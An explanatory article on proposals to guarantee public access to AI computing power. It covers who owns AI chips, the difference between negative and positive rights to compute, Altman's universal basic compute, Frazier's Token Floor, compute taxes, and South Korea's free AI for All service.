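# Proposals to treat access to computing power as a public entitlement

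## What computing power is, who holds it and what an entitlement to it would mean

Various policy proposals concerning artificial intelligence (AI) would have governments guarantee people or institutions access to the machines on which AI runs, by paying, building or regulating. Computing power, or "compute", means the number and speed of those machines' chips, or the amount of calculation the chips perform. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed giving every person a share of it. South Korea has a programme of free AI services for every resident, and many governments already allot computing time to scientists. The proposals differ over who receives what and who pays, and many of these differences stem from how compute reaches users.

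### From chips to tokens

Computing power for AI starts with the AI chip, a processor that does many simple calculations in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Nvidia sells the most AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design them. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles many of the public estimates of how many AI chips exist and who has them.

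A data centre houses thousands of chips and supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models a 100-megawatt site, which is large but no longer large enough to train the most capable models. It estimates the site's lifetime value at roughly $10 billion and its revenue at full capacity at nearly $200 million a month. An American developer needs about two years to get from project approval to running chips. Chips and other computing equipment account for most of the capital cost and sell at similar prices everywhere, so governments and companies save little by building where land or labour is cheap.

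Few users own a data centre. Instead, they rent capacity from the owners as a cloud service. The biggest owners are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI counts five in the United States: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All but Meta run large cloud businesses. A customer such as OpenAI rents chips, uses them to make a model, and sells access to it through an app or an interface that other companies' software can call. Developers charge for use of the interface by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word, and bill for both input and output tokens.

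Training a model and running it place different demands on chips. In training, the developer passes vast amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running the model, or inference, uses the finished weights to compute a reply one token at a time. A single reply needs little hardware for a short time, but the total computing power needed grows with the number of users. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half to serve around a billion users through inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

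A guarantee that covers everyday use therefore provides much less computing power than the holder would need to build a model. A thousand people with one chip-hour each can all get their questions answered, but they cannot train a model of significant size unless somebody pools their hours on chips wired together.

### Who owns compute, and who uses it

Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of US economic output. They estimate that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Chen (2026) reports in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter, 87 percent more than a year earlier. Four such quarters would total $726 billion, though not all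 of this spending is on AI hardware.

Adding up different kinds of chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. To calculate it, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Its *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of a million Google TPUv7 chips, which equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures rated speed, and real performance varies with the task.

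On this measure, Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost 4 million of them in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle a little over 1 million. By Epoch AI's count, the combined share of these five American companies rose from 63 percent of the world's total in early 2024 to 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or any capacity they rent abroad.

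OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies best known for AI, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. Epoch AI's middle estimates of compute in use in December 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI, with wide margins of error (DeepMind's figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million). Together these come to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30 percent of the world total implied by Google's quarter share. Much of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems, search features and the work of other cloud customers. A public programme could therefore buy capacity without taking it from the leading developers, but it would usually be buying from the same few hardware owners.

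Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) in November that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to sites in the United States and about 10 percent to sites in China. The American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China's share of chips is higher, at about 18 percent, but many are slower models, partly because of export controls. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres are in China, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates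 world's largest AI data centers*.

The European Union had under 5 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea, so at least one government promising AI to all its residents began with little large-scale hardware in its own country.

Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, a public programme that held 1 percent of the world's compute and bought no more would hold about 0.3 percent a year later. Anyone writing an entitlement has to choose between promising a fixed quantity, which shrinks relative to what companies have, and a fixed share, which costs more as the whole industry spends more.

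### Freedom to compute and a claim to be supplied

An entitlement is a claim to a good that a person or institution can enforce or rely on if they meet set conditions. Somebody must have a matching duty. Two quite different ideas are both called a right to compute, and they differ in what that duty requires.

A negative right obliges others, chiefly the state, to leave the holder alone. Montana created one in 2025 with its Right to Compute Act. The state may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts otherwise reserve this test for burdens on fundamental rights. The act bases the protection on property and free expression. Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed a similar guarantee for the state constitution, and the American Legislative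 Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has offered a version for other states.

A positive right to computing power would oblige someone to supply it. Montana's act gives no chips to a Montanan who owns none, and its protection most benefits people and companies with a lot of hardware. A positive right can also conflict with the kind of right the act protects. If a state with such a law ordered cloud companies to reserve a tenth of their capacity for universities, a company could argue that the order restricts the lawful use of its own machines, and the state would then have to prove a compelling interest. Whether a court would agree with the company is uncertain, but a legislature that wants both rights would be wise to write the exception into the law.

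Positive claims also come in different strengths. A constitutional right might let a person sue the government for failing to provide computing power. A statutory benefit lasts until the legislature changes the statute or underfunds it. Research computing programmes usually promise less than either, since they guarantee eligible scientists only that a panel will consider their applications. People in this debate often call all three "entitlements", which somewhat overstates what the research programmes promise.

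### Chips, cloud time, tokens or a finished service

A guarantee can apply at any point along the supply chain. For example, the state could give chips to a university hospital that wants AI to analyse its patient records. The hospital could then train its own model or run any model whose weights are public, keep the records on site, and continue working whatever a supplier decides. It would also have to pay for electricity, cooling and specialist staff, and its chips would lose value as faster ones appeared.

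Cloud time removes most of those burdens. The hospital can still choose its software and train a model, but the provider owns the machines, writes the terms of use and can suspend the account.

If the hospital receives an allowance of tokens, it decides what to ask and how to build the answers into its own programs, but the developer decides which models to offer, when to withdraw them and what they will refuse to do. The hospital cannot inspect the weights of a closed model, so if the model changes and the results shift, the hospital may be unable to find out why. A million tokens from a small model also differ greatly in cost and usefulness from a million tokens from a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), so an entitlement that does not name the model lets the supplier choose the cheaper one.

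A finished service, such as a free chatbot, requires the least from its user and leaves the supplier with the most control. The operator sets the limits, the default language, the filters and the rules on keeping conversations. This may suit somebody who wants help with a tax form, but it is close to useless for the hospital. A budget spent on finished services can reach a great many people, while the same budget spent at the other end of the chain can give a few institutions real independence.

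### The reasons for an entitlement

The reason advocates give most readily is fair opportunity. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) predicts that demand for AI will outgrow the energy and networks it depends on, and that providers will ration access through more expensive tiers, usage caps, regional limits and preferential deals for some institutions. The paper argues that people who can pay will then "borrow" abilities that others spent years acquiring, and that schools and employers will unintentionally reward access instead of merit. No existing law prevents this. The EU's AI Act, for example, places safety and transparency duties on providers but gives citizens no right to use their services.

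Crowcroft and colleagues also make an argument about ownership. Developers train models largely on text, images and research that the public produced over centuries. Patents and copyrights expire because knowledge is supposed to return to everyone eventually, and public libraries put that principle into practice. Crowcroft and colleagues argue that selling the resulting AI only to those who can afford it privatises the benefits of a common inheritance. The right they propose covers access to the outputs of AI, and it is "intergenerational" because today's access must not use up energy and resources that later generations will need.

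The forecast is weaker than the argument from inheritance. To show how demand might grow, they suppose that 1.47 billion phone users each send 60 AI requests a second at peak, or 88 billion requests a second worldwide. That is an extreme upper limit, because it assumes that every user peaks at the same moment. Access has widened so far, with one company alone serving around a billion people, though access to the newest models could still be scarce because they are expensive to run. The argument from inheritance does not depend on the forecast, but the library analogy only partly supports it. Once a work is in the public domain, another reader costs almost nothing, whereas every AI reply occupies a chip and draws power. The public's contribution to the training data may well support a claim on the model or its profits, but a claim on somebody else's electricity needs further argument. A tax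 on AI companies, paid out in cash, would also compensate the public for that contribution.

The scientific reason for public access is that researchers outside the large companies need compute to build models and to check the companies' claims about theirs. An international collaboration called BigScience trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer. Garrido-Merchán (2026) cites this case in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* as evidence that such work is possible without a corporate owner. Because the public benefits through the research, this argument supports access for people with good projects, but not an equal supply for everyone.

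Political participation gives a reason for an entitlement that does apply to everyone. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) holds that one person, one vote assumes citizens bring roughly uniform cognitive capacity to a common decision. If that capacity comes to depend on which model a citizen can run, and on who trained it, then citizens will need access to the best models to take part effectively. The premise is disputable, since many democrats defend equal votes on the ground that citizens have equal standing and equally weighty interests, whatever their abilities, and voters have always differed in schooling, leisure and money. A narrower argument about unequal influence survives that objection. Someone with a frontier model can draft objections to a planning decision, read a 900-page bill overnight or flood a consultation with submissions, and a neighbour without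 one cannot keep up.

Lovén also worries about private power. Markets for large models tend towards concentration because of the capital they need, the pull of data and talent, and regulation that incidentally favours large firms. He proposes governing compute and models as a commons, in the tradition of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without a private owner or a central authority. Garrido-Merchán sets out the eight principles Ostrom drew from these cases, including clear boundaries around the resource and its members, a say for users in changing the rules, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence.

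Compute fits the commons model imperfectly. Ostrom's classic cases concern resources that are hard to keep people from using, and where one person's use leaves less for others. Using a chip does leave less for others, but a password is enough to keep anyone out. Lovén calls this infrastructure rival in production and non-rival in inference. The claim about inference is true of a model's weights, since copying them takes nothing from the original, but false of the chips, which users compete for at peak hours. Garrido-Merchán answers that a commons depends on who holds the right to decide, and that people can decide collectively even where exclusion is easy. On that reading, the commons argument would give members a vote on how to share the machines but would not guarantee anyone a particular amount.

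Lovén acknowledges that a cooperative that hands out computing time moves the gatekeeping from investors to whoever writes the allocation rules. He also notes that national AI programmes tend to be captured by the favoured domestic companies that supply them. Providing only open models or only public compute may even do harm. Without public compute, only those who own GPUs can scrutinise open models. If public compute only gives access to closed models, the cooperative's managers become the new gatekeepers. He would therefore tie the two together, for instance by requiring cooperatives to provide open models. It is also unclear whether guaranteed access disperses power at all, since a government that buys the access from hyperscalers adds to their revenue.

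### The five forms of proposal

Each form combines a recipient, a unit, a supplier and a payer in its own way, and actual schemes sometimes mix them.

| Form | Recipient | Unit | Supplier | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allotment (universal basic compute) | Every person | A share of compute, or tokens | AI developers and cloud companies | Taxpayers or AI companies, depending on the version |
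| Free state-backed AI service | Every resident | Use of a finished service | AI companies working with the state | Mainly taxpayers |
| Public computing centres | Researchers, sometimes small firms | Hours of chip time | Public centres, or capacity that the state pools | Taxpayers |
| Vouchers, subsidised prices and reserved capacity | Eligible researchers and firms | Credit, or chip-hours at a discount | Mostly commercial clouds | Taxpayers, or the provider where it must reserve capacity |
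| Utility-style rules for cloud providers | All customers | Service on fair terms | Cloud companies | The customers themselves |

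## A fixed allotment of compute or tokens for every person

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment from the state to every person, with no means test or conditions on spending. Universal basic compute replaces the cash with AI computing capacity, which each person would receive as time on chips or tokens from a model. Its advocates have published little detail, so some of the hardest choices are still open, including whether people may sell their allotment.

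### Altman's versions of the idea

In 2016 Altman grew concerned about what AI would do to jobs, and he organised a trial that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, TechSpot reports. In May 2024 he told the All-In podcast that the future might hold "universal basic compute" instead of cash. Everybody would get a slice of the compute behind GPT-7, a model OpenAI had yet to build, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He described this as owning part of the productivity, according to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. In the same interview he said that OpenAI had not managed to offer even GPT-4-level technology to free users, because it was very expensive.

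Altman raised the idea in half a sentence of his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He feared that AI could upset the balance of power between capital and labour, and was open to a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He added that driving down the cost of AI might have the same effect, and estimated that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. If it falls far enough for everyone to afford a lot of AI, an allotment would be unnecessary.

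Altman gave numbers in July 2025 on episode *#599* of the comedian Theo Von's podcast, This Past Weekend. He described two possible futures. In one, everybody uses something like GPT-7 for free, and that alone makes people richer. In the other, the owners of the computing clusters collect most of the value from new medicines and energy sources, and society has to find a way to share it. For the second, he supposed that the world produces 20 quintillion tokens a year. The ordinary market would get 12 quintillion, and 8 billion people would divide the other 8 quintillion equally, with the right to sell their tokens or pool them. He put each person's share at a trillion tokens, but 8 quintillion divided by 8 billion is a billion, or about 2.7 million a day. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, each share would be worth $1,000 a year and the whole allotment $8 trillion. Altman said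 that he was making up the numbers and that the plan might be a bad idea.

By April 2026 Altman believed in basic income less than he once had. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as now preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Unlike shares, which are a claim on a company's profits, tokens are a claim on something the company sells. Altman had also said in the Von interview that he would rather have a stake that compounds than a monthly cheque.

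### The Token Floor and Meta's auction

The most concrete proposal for the United States comes from Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026), he asks Congress to create an AI Access Fund and to have the Treasury negotiate bulk purchases from certified AI providers. Under what he calls the Token Floor, every American would get a monthly allocation of tokens to spend on any certified model.

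Frazier's example is Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer used AI to draft an eviction notice and her insurer used it to deny a claim, while her free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges. Frazier cites evidence that legal representation lowers the chance of removal in deportation cases by 35 percentage points, and a study in which law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' 75 percent of the time. These figures suggest that legal help matters and that AI might supply some of it, but neither measures what happens when tenants use AI to fight an eviction. Frazier does not say how large the monthly allocation would be or whether Maria could sell it.

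Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a different plan the same month, *The Future is for Everyone*, which promises free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people. Those who want more compute will pay for it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Frazier objects that an auction does not guarantee anyone anything. The free version is not an entitlement either, because Meta decides how much compute it includes and can reduce that amount at any time.

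Compute is finite, as Zuckerberg acknowledges, so every allotment scheme will need a way to decide whose job runs first at busy hours. An auction provides one, because higher prices lead people with less urgent work to wait until night. Zuckerberg also says that the auction will send capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". Daly rightly rejects this claim in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. Bids depend on wealth as well as need. A landlord's law firm can bid $500 for compute to help it win an eviction case, while the tenant who could lose her home may have $20.

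Zuckerberg argues for wide access using the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win bad cases, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. This argument works only if the lawyers are about equally good. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* observes that he does not discuss a world in which everyone has access but some people have far more compute. An auction would tend to produce that world. A government could keep the auction but avoid this inequality by giving everyone the same number of bidding points each month. People would then save their points for the hours and tasks that matter most to them.

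### Three ways to fix the guarantee

A law could promise each person a share of computing capacity, a sum of money to spend on AI, or access to AI that meets a standard of performance. These may cost the same in the first year but very different amounts by the third.

With a share of capacity, each person receives

s × C / P

where s is the fraction of capacity set aside, C is total capacity and P is the number of people. Epoch AI's estimates for Google imply that C was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If it grows by that factor over the whole of 2026, C will be about 52 million at the end of December. Altman's example sets aside 8 of every 20 tokens, so s is 0.4, and with 8 billion people the formula gives

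0.4 × 52,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0026 H100-equivalents each

or the use of one H100 for about 3 minutes and 45 seconds a day.

Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, divided among about a billion users, came to 75 seconds of H100 time per user per day at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimates. Altman's 40 percent share, taken from the smaller world total at that date, would have given each person only slightly more, 86 seconds a day, and would have required more compute than the five leading developers used between them. The gain would have gone mainly to people who used no AI and to free users, who presumably get less than the average.

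A national scheme looks more manageable. One percent of the world's capacity, divided among 340 million US residents, would give each a little over two minutes of H100 time a day. A large model can't run on a small fraction of one chip, so in practice people would receive their time as tokens from a shared service. The number of tokens a chip can produce in a minute also changes. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The inference estimate accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. A promise of tokens would therefore have become easier to keep than a promise of chip time.

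Promising money is simpler than promising compute or tokens. A credit of $10 a month for 340 million residents would cost $40.8 billion a year, about Anthropic's current annualized spending on compute, as estimated by Epoch AI. The Treasury would know the cost in advance, but what the credit buys would depend on market prices. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75 percent at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. A $10 credit would have paid for 33 answers at the first price and 25,000 at the second.

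If the government guarantees a standard of performance instead, it keeps that saving. Roodman and Bye found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, falls about 13-fold a year. A person with a fixed number of tokens would not necessarily see a 13-fold gain, because the drop in cost may come from fewer tokens, cheaper tokens or both. The cost of finished work probably falls more slowly, since a person still has to check the results.

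The table starts all three guarantees at $40.8 billion and applies these rates. It also relies on an estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year, and on the assumption that a dollar spent renting compute does too.

| Guarantee | First year | Second year | Third year | What each person gets in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
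| Fixed share of capacity | $40.8 billion | $71 billion | $124 billion | 6.8 times the original chip time |
| Fixed credit of $10 a month | $40.8 billion | $40.8 billion | $40.8 billion | 2.2 times the original chip time |
| Fixed standard of performance | $40.8 billion | $3.1 billion | $0.24 billion | The original performance |

The last row is the least certain. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the benchmark and the performance level.

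The fixed standard is also cheap because it goes out of date. A guarantee of the best AI of early 2023 would cost almost nothing today, but it would be little help to Maria against a law firm with a current model. If Congress raised the standard every year to match the frontier, most of the saving would disappear, because the cost of running frontier-level models keeps rising, according to *The Price of Progress*. A standard about a year behind the best available model seems a sensible compromise. Most of the early fall in cost would already have happened, and the gap between people who pay and people who don't would be limited to about a year.

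### Choosing a provider and proving who you are

A slice of GPT-7 is a claim on one company's product, like store credit. Frazier thinks giving one company such control could produce a "tokenocracy" of its own. He insists that people must be able to spend their tokens with any certified provider, so that Maria would choose her model "the way she chooses her bank".

People can move between banks because a dollar is worth the same at each, but a token's value depends on the model. If tokens from a small model and a frontier model counted equally against Maria's allowance, she would always pick the frontier model and the Treasury would pay for it. To avoid this, the Treasury could publish an exchange rate for every model and revise it whenever prices change. More simply, it could give Maria $10 and let providers charge their normal prices, which would make the Token Floor a voucher for AI services.

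Somebody also has to certify the providers. Strict security and reliability tests would protect users, but small companies that host open models might not be able to afford them, which could leave users with only the few largest firms to choose from.

A national scheme can establish eligibility fairly easily from tax or social security records, but it still has to decide whether to include non-citizens and children. Excluding children would cut the American bill by roughly a fifth. Altman's global version has no existing register to use, so it would need another way to stop people from enrolling more than once to collect extra allotments. One of his other ventures, Worldcoin, tried to prevent duplicate enrollment by scanning people's irises, and gave $50 in cryptocurrency to those who enrolled. Spain, France and Portugal temporarily banned it over privacy, and Kenya told it to stop operating.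 TechSpot expects a universal compute scheme to attract similar scrutiny.

### Resale, and goods instead of cash

Economists usually start from the view that giving people cash is better than giving them goods, because they can buy the same goods or something more useful. This argument applies differently to three people who each get a $10 monthly credit for AI. A programmer who already spends $200 a month on AI saves $10 of her own money, so to her the credit is the same as cash. A retired man would pay no more than $4 for a month of AI. If he is allowed to sell his credit and a broker pays him $9 for it, he is $9 better off. If he is not allowed to sell it, the credit is worth $4 to him, though the state may pay $10 for it. A shopkeeper who has never tried AI guesses that it is worth nothing to him, but he may be wrong, and a credit he cannot sell might lead him to try it and find out.

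If people can freely resell their allotment, it is close to a cash payment at the market price, less the broker's fee, and the state could more simply send money. Poor people would probably sell first because they need cash most, and businesses would buy most of the credits. Resale would therefore spread income but might do little to spread the use of AI.

A ban on resale keeps the credits with the people who received them but leads to some waste, and the amount depends on the contract with the provider. Tokens are generated only when someone uses them, so if the Treasury pays only for the tokens people use, the rest cost nothing. But because the tokens are free to recipients, someone may still use $10 of computing on pictures he would not have paid $4 for. If the Treasury has bought a block of capacity in advance, the provider keeps the money whether or not anybody uses it.

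Frazier's bulk purchase makes resale harder to allow. If the Treasury negotiates a price of $7 for credit that retails for $10, a keen user gets more from the credit than from $7 in cash, which is a good argument for giving the credit. But if recipients can sell it, companies, which are the provider's best customers, will buy the discounted credit instead of paying full price. Providers will therefore offer a large discount only if the government bans resale and enforces the ban. Enforcement would be difficult because a person could run a company's prompts through his own account for a fee, and the provider would have to examine what people use their accounts for to catch him.

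Whether people should be allowed to sell their allotment depends on the reason for the entitlement. If citizens need AI to take part in politics or defend themselves in court, a person who sells the allotment loses the protection it was meant to provide, so a ban on sales makes sense. If the public deserves a return because its writing trained the models, people should be free to sell, and cash would serve just as well. Altman wants the entitlement to give people agency. He thinks they need a voice in the future and that a dividend alone would not feel good. Tradable tokens would give people something to direct, but so would money, which they could use for many more purposes.

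Donation and pooling are easier to defend than sale. If a million people each donated the 0.0026 H100-equivalents from the worked example to a medical charity, it would have 2,600. The charity could train a useful model with that capacity if the scheme delivered it as chips wired together in one place. It could not do so if the scheme handed out only tokens from finished models, however many people donated.

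### Levies, existing funds and a compute tax

Frazier suggests two sources of money. One is a levy on the revenue of frontier model providers above a threshold. If those providers had combined revenue of $200 billion a year, a $10 monthly credit for every resident would require a rate of just over 20 percent. Much of the money would return to the same companies when people spent their credits, but not in proportion to what each had paid. A company that sells mostly to businesses would pay the levy and redeem few credits, while the owner of a popular chatbot might get back more than it paid.

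His other source of funding is the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet connections in the United States. Since people need a connection to use their tokens, taking money from the fund could hurt some of the households that the Token Floor is meant to help.

Other people propose a compute tax, a charge on computing resources. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, which opposes the tax, describes two groups of supporters. Some want to slow automation by making it more expensive. Others expect AI to reduce demand for human work and want to replace the lost revenue, since taxes on wages and other personal income supply over three-quarters of US tax revenue. The economist Simon Johnson has called the tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang also backs it.

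*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht 2026) gives the fullest case against a compute tax. Albrecht relies first on a result by economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that governments should tax what consumers buy and not the inputs to production. A tax on an input leads firms to use less of it even where it is the most efficient choice, so the economy produces less from the same resources. Compute is an input to drug research, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else, and the tax would make all of these more expensive. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in a Brookings Institution paper that both critics cite, compare the tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

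Albrecht also argues that the tax would discourage investment in data centres, and that workers would bear much of the cost through lower wages. He says companies could move their computing to Canada or the Gulf states, and legislators would struggle to write a definition that covers training a language model but not running a video game or a phone's autocorrect. Every exemption would attract lobbyists. He adds that the revenue would be too small to matter.

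The argument about inputs is strong, though the Diamond-Mirrlees result assumes competitive markets, and a handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips. The argument about revenue depends on what the money is for. The five largest cloud operators are spending on property and equipment at a rate of about $726 billion a year. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every US resident would cost $4.08 trillion a year, more than five times that spending, so no tax on compute could pay for it. A credit of $10 a month would require a 5.6 percent tax on the same spending. The actual rate would have to be higher, because some of the spending is outside the United States or unrelated to AI, and because companies would respond to the tax. Albrecht notes that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a low rate does comparatively little damage.

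A compute tax is still an odd way to pay for compute, because it can raise the price of what it funds. If providers passed on a 10 percent tax in full, a $10 credit would buy what $9.09 bought before, and people who pay for their own AI would get less too. Korinek and Lockwood view a tax on AI services more favourably if it applies to consumers and exempts business purchases, which avoids most of the damage to production. Its base would be smaller, since businesses buy much of the AI on sale. General taxation has the broadest base and could raise $40.8 billion, but the programme would then compete for money with everything else the government funds.

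### Whether compute would hold its value

One argument for giving people compute instead of money is that a unit of a future model could be worth more than cash. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* attributes this argument to Altman. Whether it is true depends on what the person owns.

Chip time loses value quickly. If a dollar buys 49 percent more performance each year, the price of a fixed amount of computing falls by about a third annually. A claim on $100 worth of chip time would be worth $67 after one year and about $14 after five. These values are already adjusted for inflation, since Epoch AI's figures are in constant dollars. By comparison, $100 in cash would still buy $86 worth of goods after five years of 3 percent inflation. A right to a fixed level of AI performance would lose value even faster than chip time. If the price of that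 performance fell 13-fold a year, a $100 claim would be worth under $8 after one year.

Chip time sometimes keeps its value better. Epoch AI found almost no improvement in performance per dollar through mid-2024, followed by a doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. A shortage could also push up rental prices for a while, even as chips improve. But anyone who saved chip time for years would be betting that the shortage will last through several generations of hardware.

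If recent trends continued, a permanent share of the world's computing capacity would gain about 74 percent in value each year, because capacity grows 2.6-fold annually while the price per unit falls by a third. The gain comes from new hardware, which someone has to pay for. If the government buys the chips needed to keep each person's share constant, taxpayers finance the increase. If the holders have to pay, they are making an investment that many could not afford.

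Compute can become more useful while its price falls. An hour on the same chip does more each year as models improve, just as a cheap laptop can now do what an expensive one could not in 2005. This growing usefulness is a reason to want plenty of compute every month, but not a good reason to treat it as savings.

People who want wealth from AI would do better with a claim on profits than with a compute allotment, and Altman's preference for collective ownership leads to such a claim. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes one such policy, universal basic capital, in which the government gives people assets such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, and they live off the dividends. Like a compute allotment, shares can lose value. They also raise the same question about resale. A person in debt may sell them at once, so the government might limit sales. A shareholder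 can pay for AI out of dividends, but has no guarantee that a provider will serve her or that the dividends will cover the price.

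## Free AI services for every resident

A government can also promise people a finished service, such as a chatbot, and leave the operator to find however much compute it needs. South Korea plans to do this for its whole population through AI for All (also translated as AI for Everyone), which is due to open on 15 December 2026. Koh (2026) reports in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, an article on the government's website, that the service will have no extra cost and no limit on use.

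### A basic right or an industrial policy

President Lee Jae Myung campaigned for an "AI basic society", in which the state guarantees everyone a minimum of access to AI. His science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, a former business executive, disagreed with him at a cabinet meeting in the summer, according to Kim Won-bae, an editorial writer at the JoongAng Ilbo newspaper. Bae said that the AI service would be free through 2028 and that private companies would then take over. Lee replied that many people who had become used to the service would stop using it if they had to start paying. He suggested giving everyone a free minimum and charging for better features.

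Bae wants the state to create the first demand for Korean AI so that Korean companies can grow. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, made a similar argument on Facebook in July, writing that the government would take on the early risk and leave once the market could support itself. On this view, the programme succeeds when the subsidy ends. If access is a right, however, the government has to keep paying for people who cannot afford AI and reach those who are hardest to reach.

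*AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) reports that AI for All will focus on the roughly 21 million people in South Korea who use generative AI for free, since only about 2 million users pay. They mostly use American services. ChatGPT had 23.45 million Korean users in April 2026, Gemini had 8.45 million and Claude had 2.41 million, according to tender documents cited in The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026). The government worries that the foreign companies could raise prices, tighten the limits on free accounts or withdraw, and the programme is mainly meant to protect these 21 million people if that happens.

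The other 28 million or so residents could gain more, but price probably does not stop them from using AI, since free chatbots have existed for four years. A retired farmer who does not install apps needs another way to use these services, and at least one of the operators is building one.

### The tender and the three consortia

The science ministry opened the tender on 13 July and took applications until 11 August. It wanted two or three operators so that none would have a monopoly. Six groups applied, and on 28 August the ministry chose consortia led by the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which owns the messenger KakaoTalk. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) lists their members and models.

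| Lead company | Service | How people reach it | Main models | Some of the partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.ll | Phone calls and text messages, and its existing AI app | A.X K2, with models from Upstage, Motif and LG | Shinhan Card, Tmap Mobility, Liner |
| KT | EeumCube | The web portal Daum, shopping and property sites, television | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, with models from Upstage and Motif | Musinsa, Zigbang, the state education broadcaster |
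| Kakao | Dr. TalkTalk | KakaoTalk | Kanana, with models from LG | Seoul National University Hospital, Shinhan Bank, LG Electronics |

SK Telecom's service is the one for the farmer. He dials a number or sends a text, and the AI answers without an app.

The tender also reserves most of the work for Korean models. The Next Web reports that at least half of each system must run on domestic models and that other domestic companies must supply at least 30 percent more. Kim and Han give the same total of 80 percent. The rule's effect depends on whether the percentage counts requests or tokens. If it counts requests, an operator could answer the four easiest of every five questions with a Korean model and send the hardest, which may use most of the tokens, to a foreign one. Counting tokens would prevent this. Bae expects domestic models to improve as more people use them, and hard requests probably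 help with that more than easy ones.

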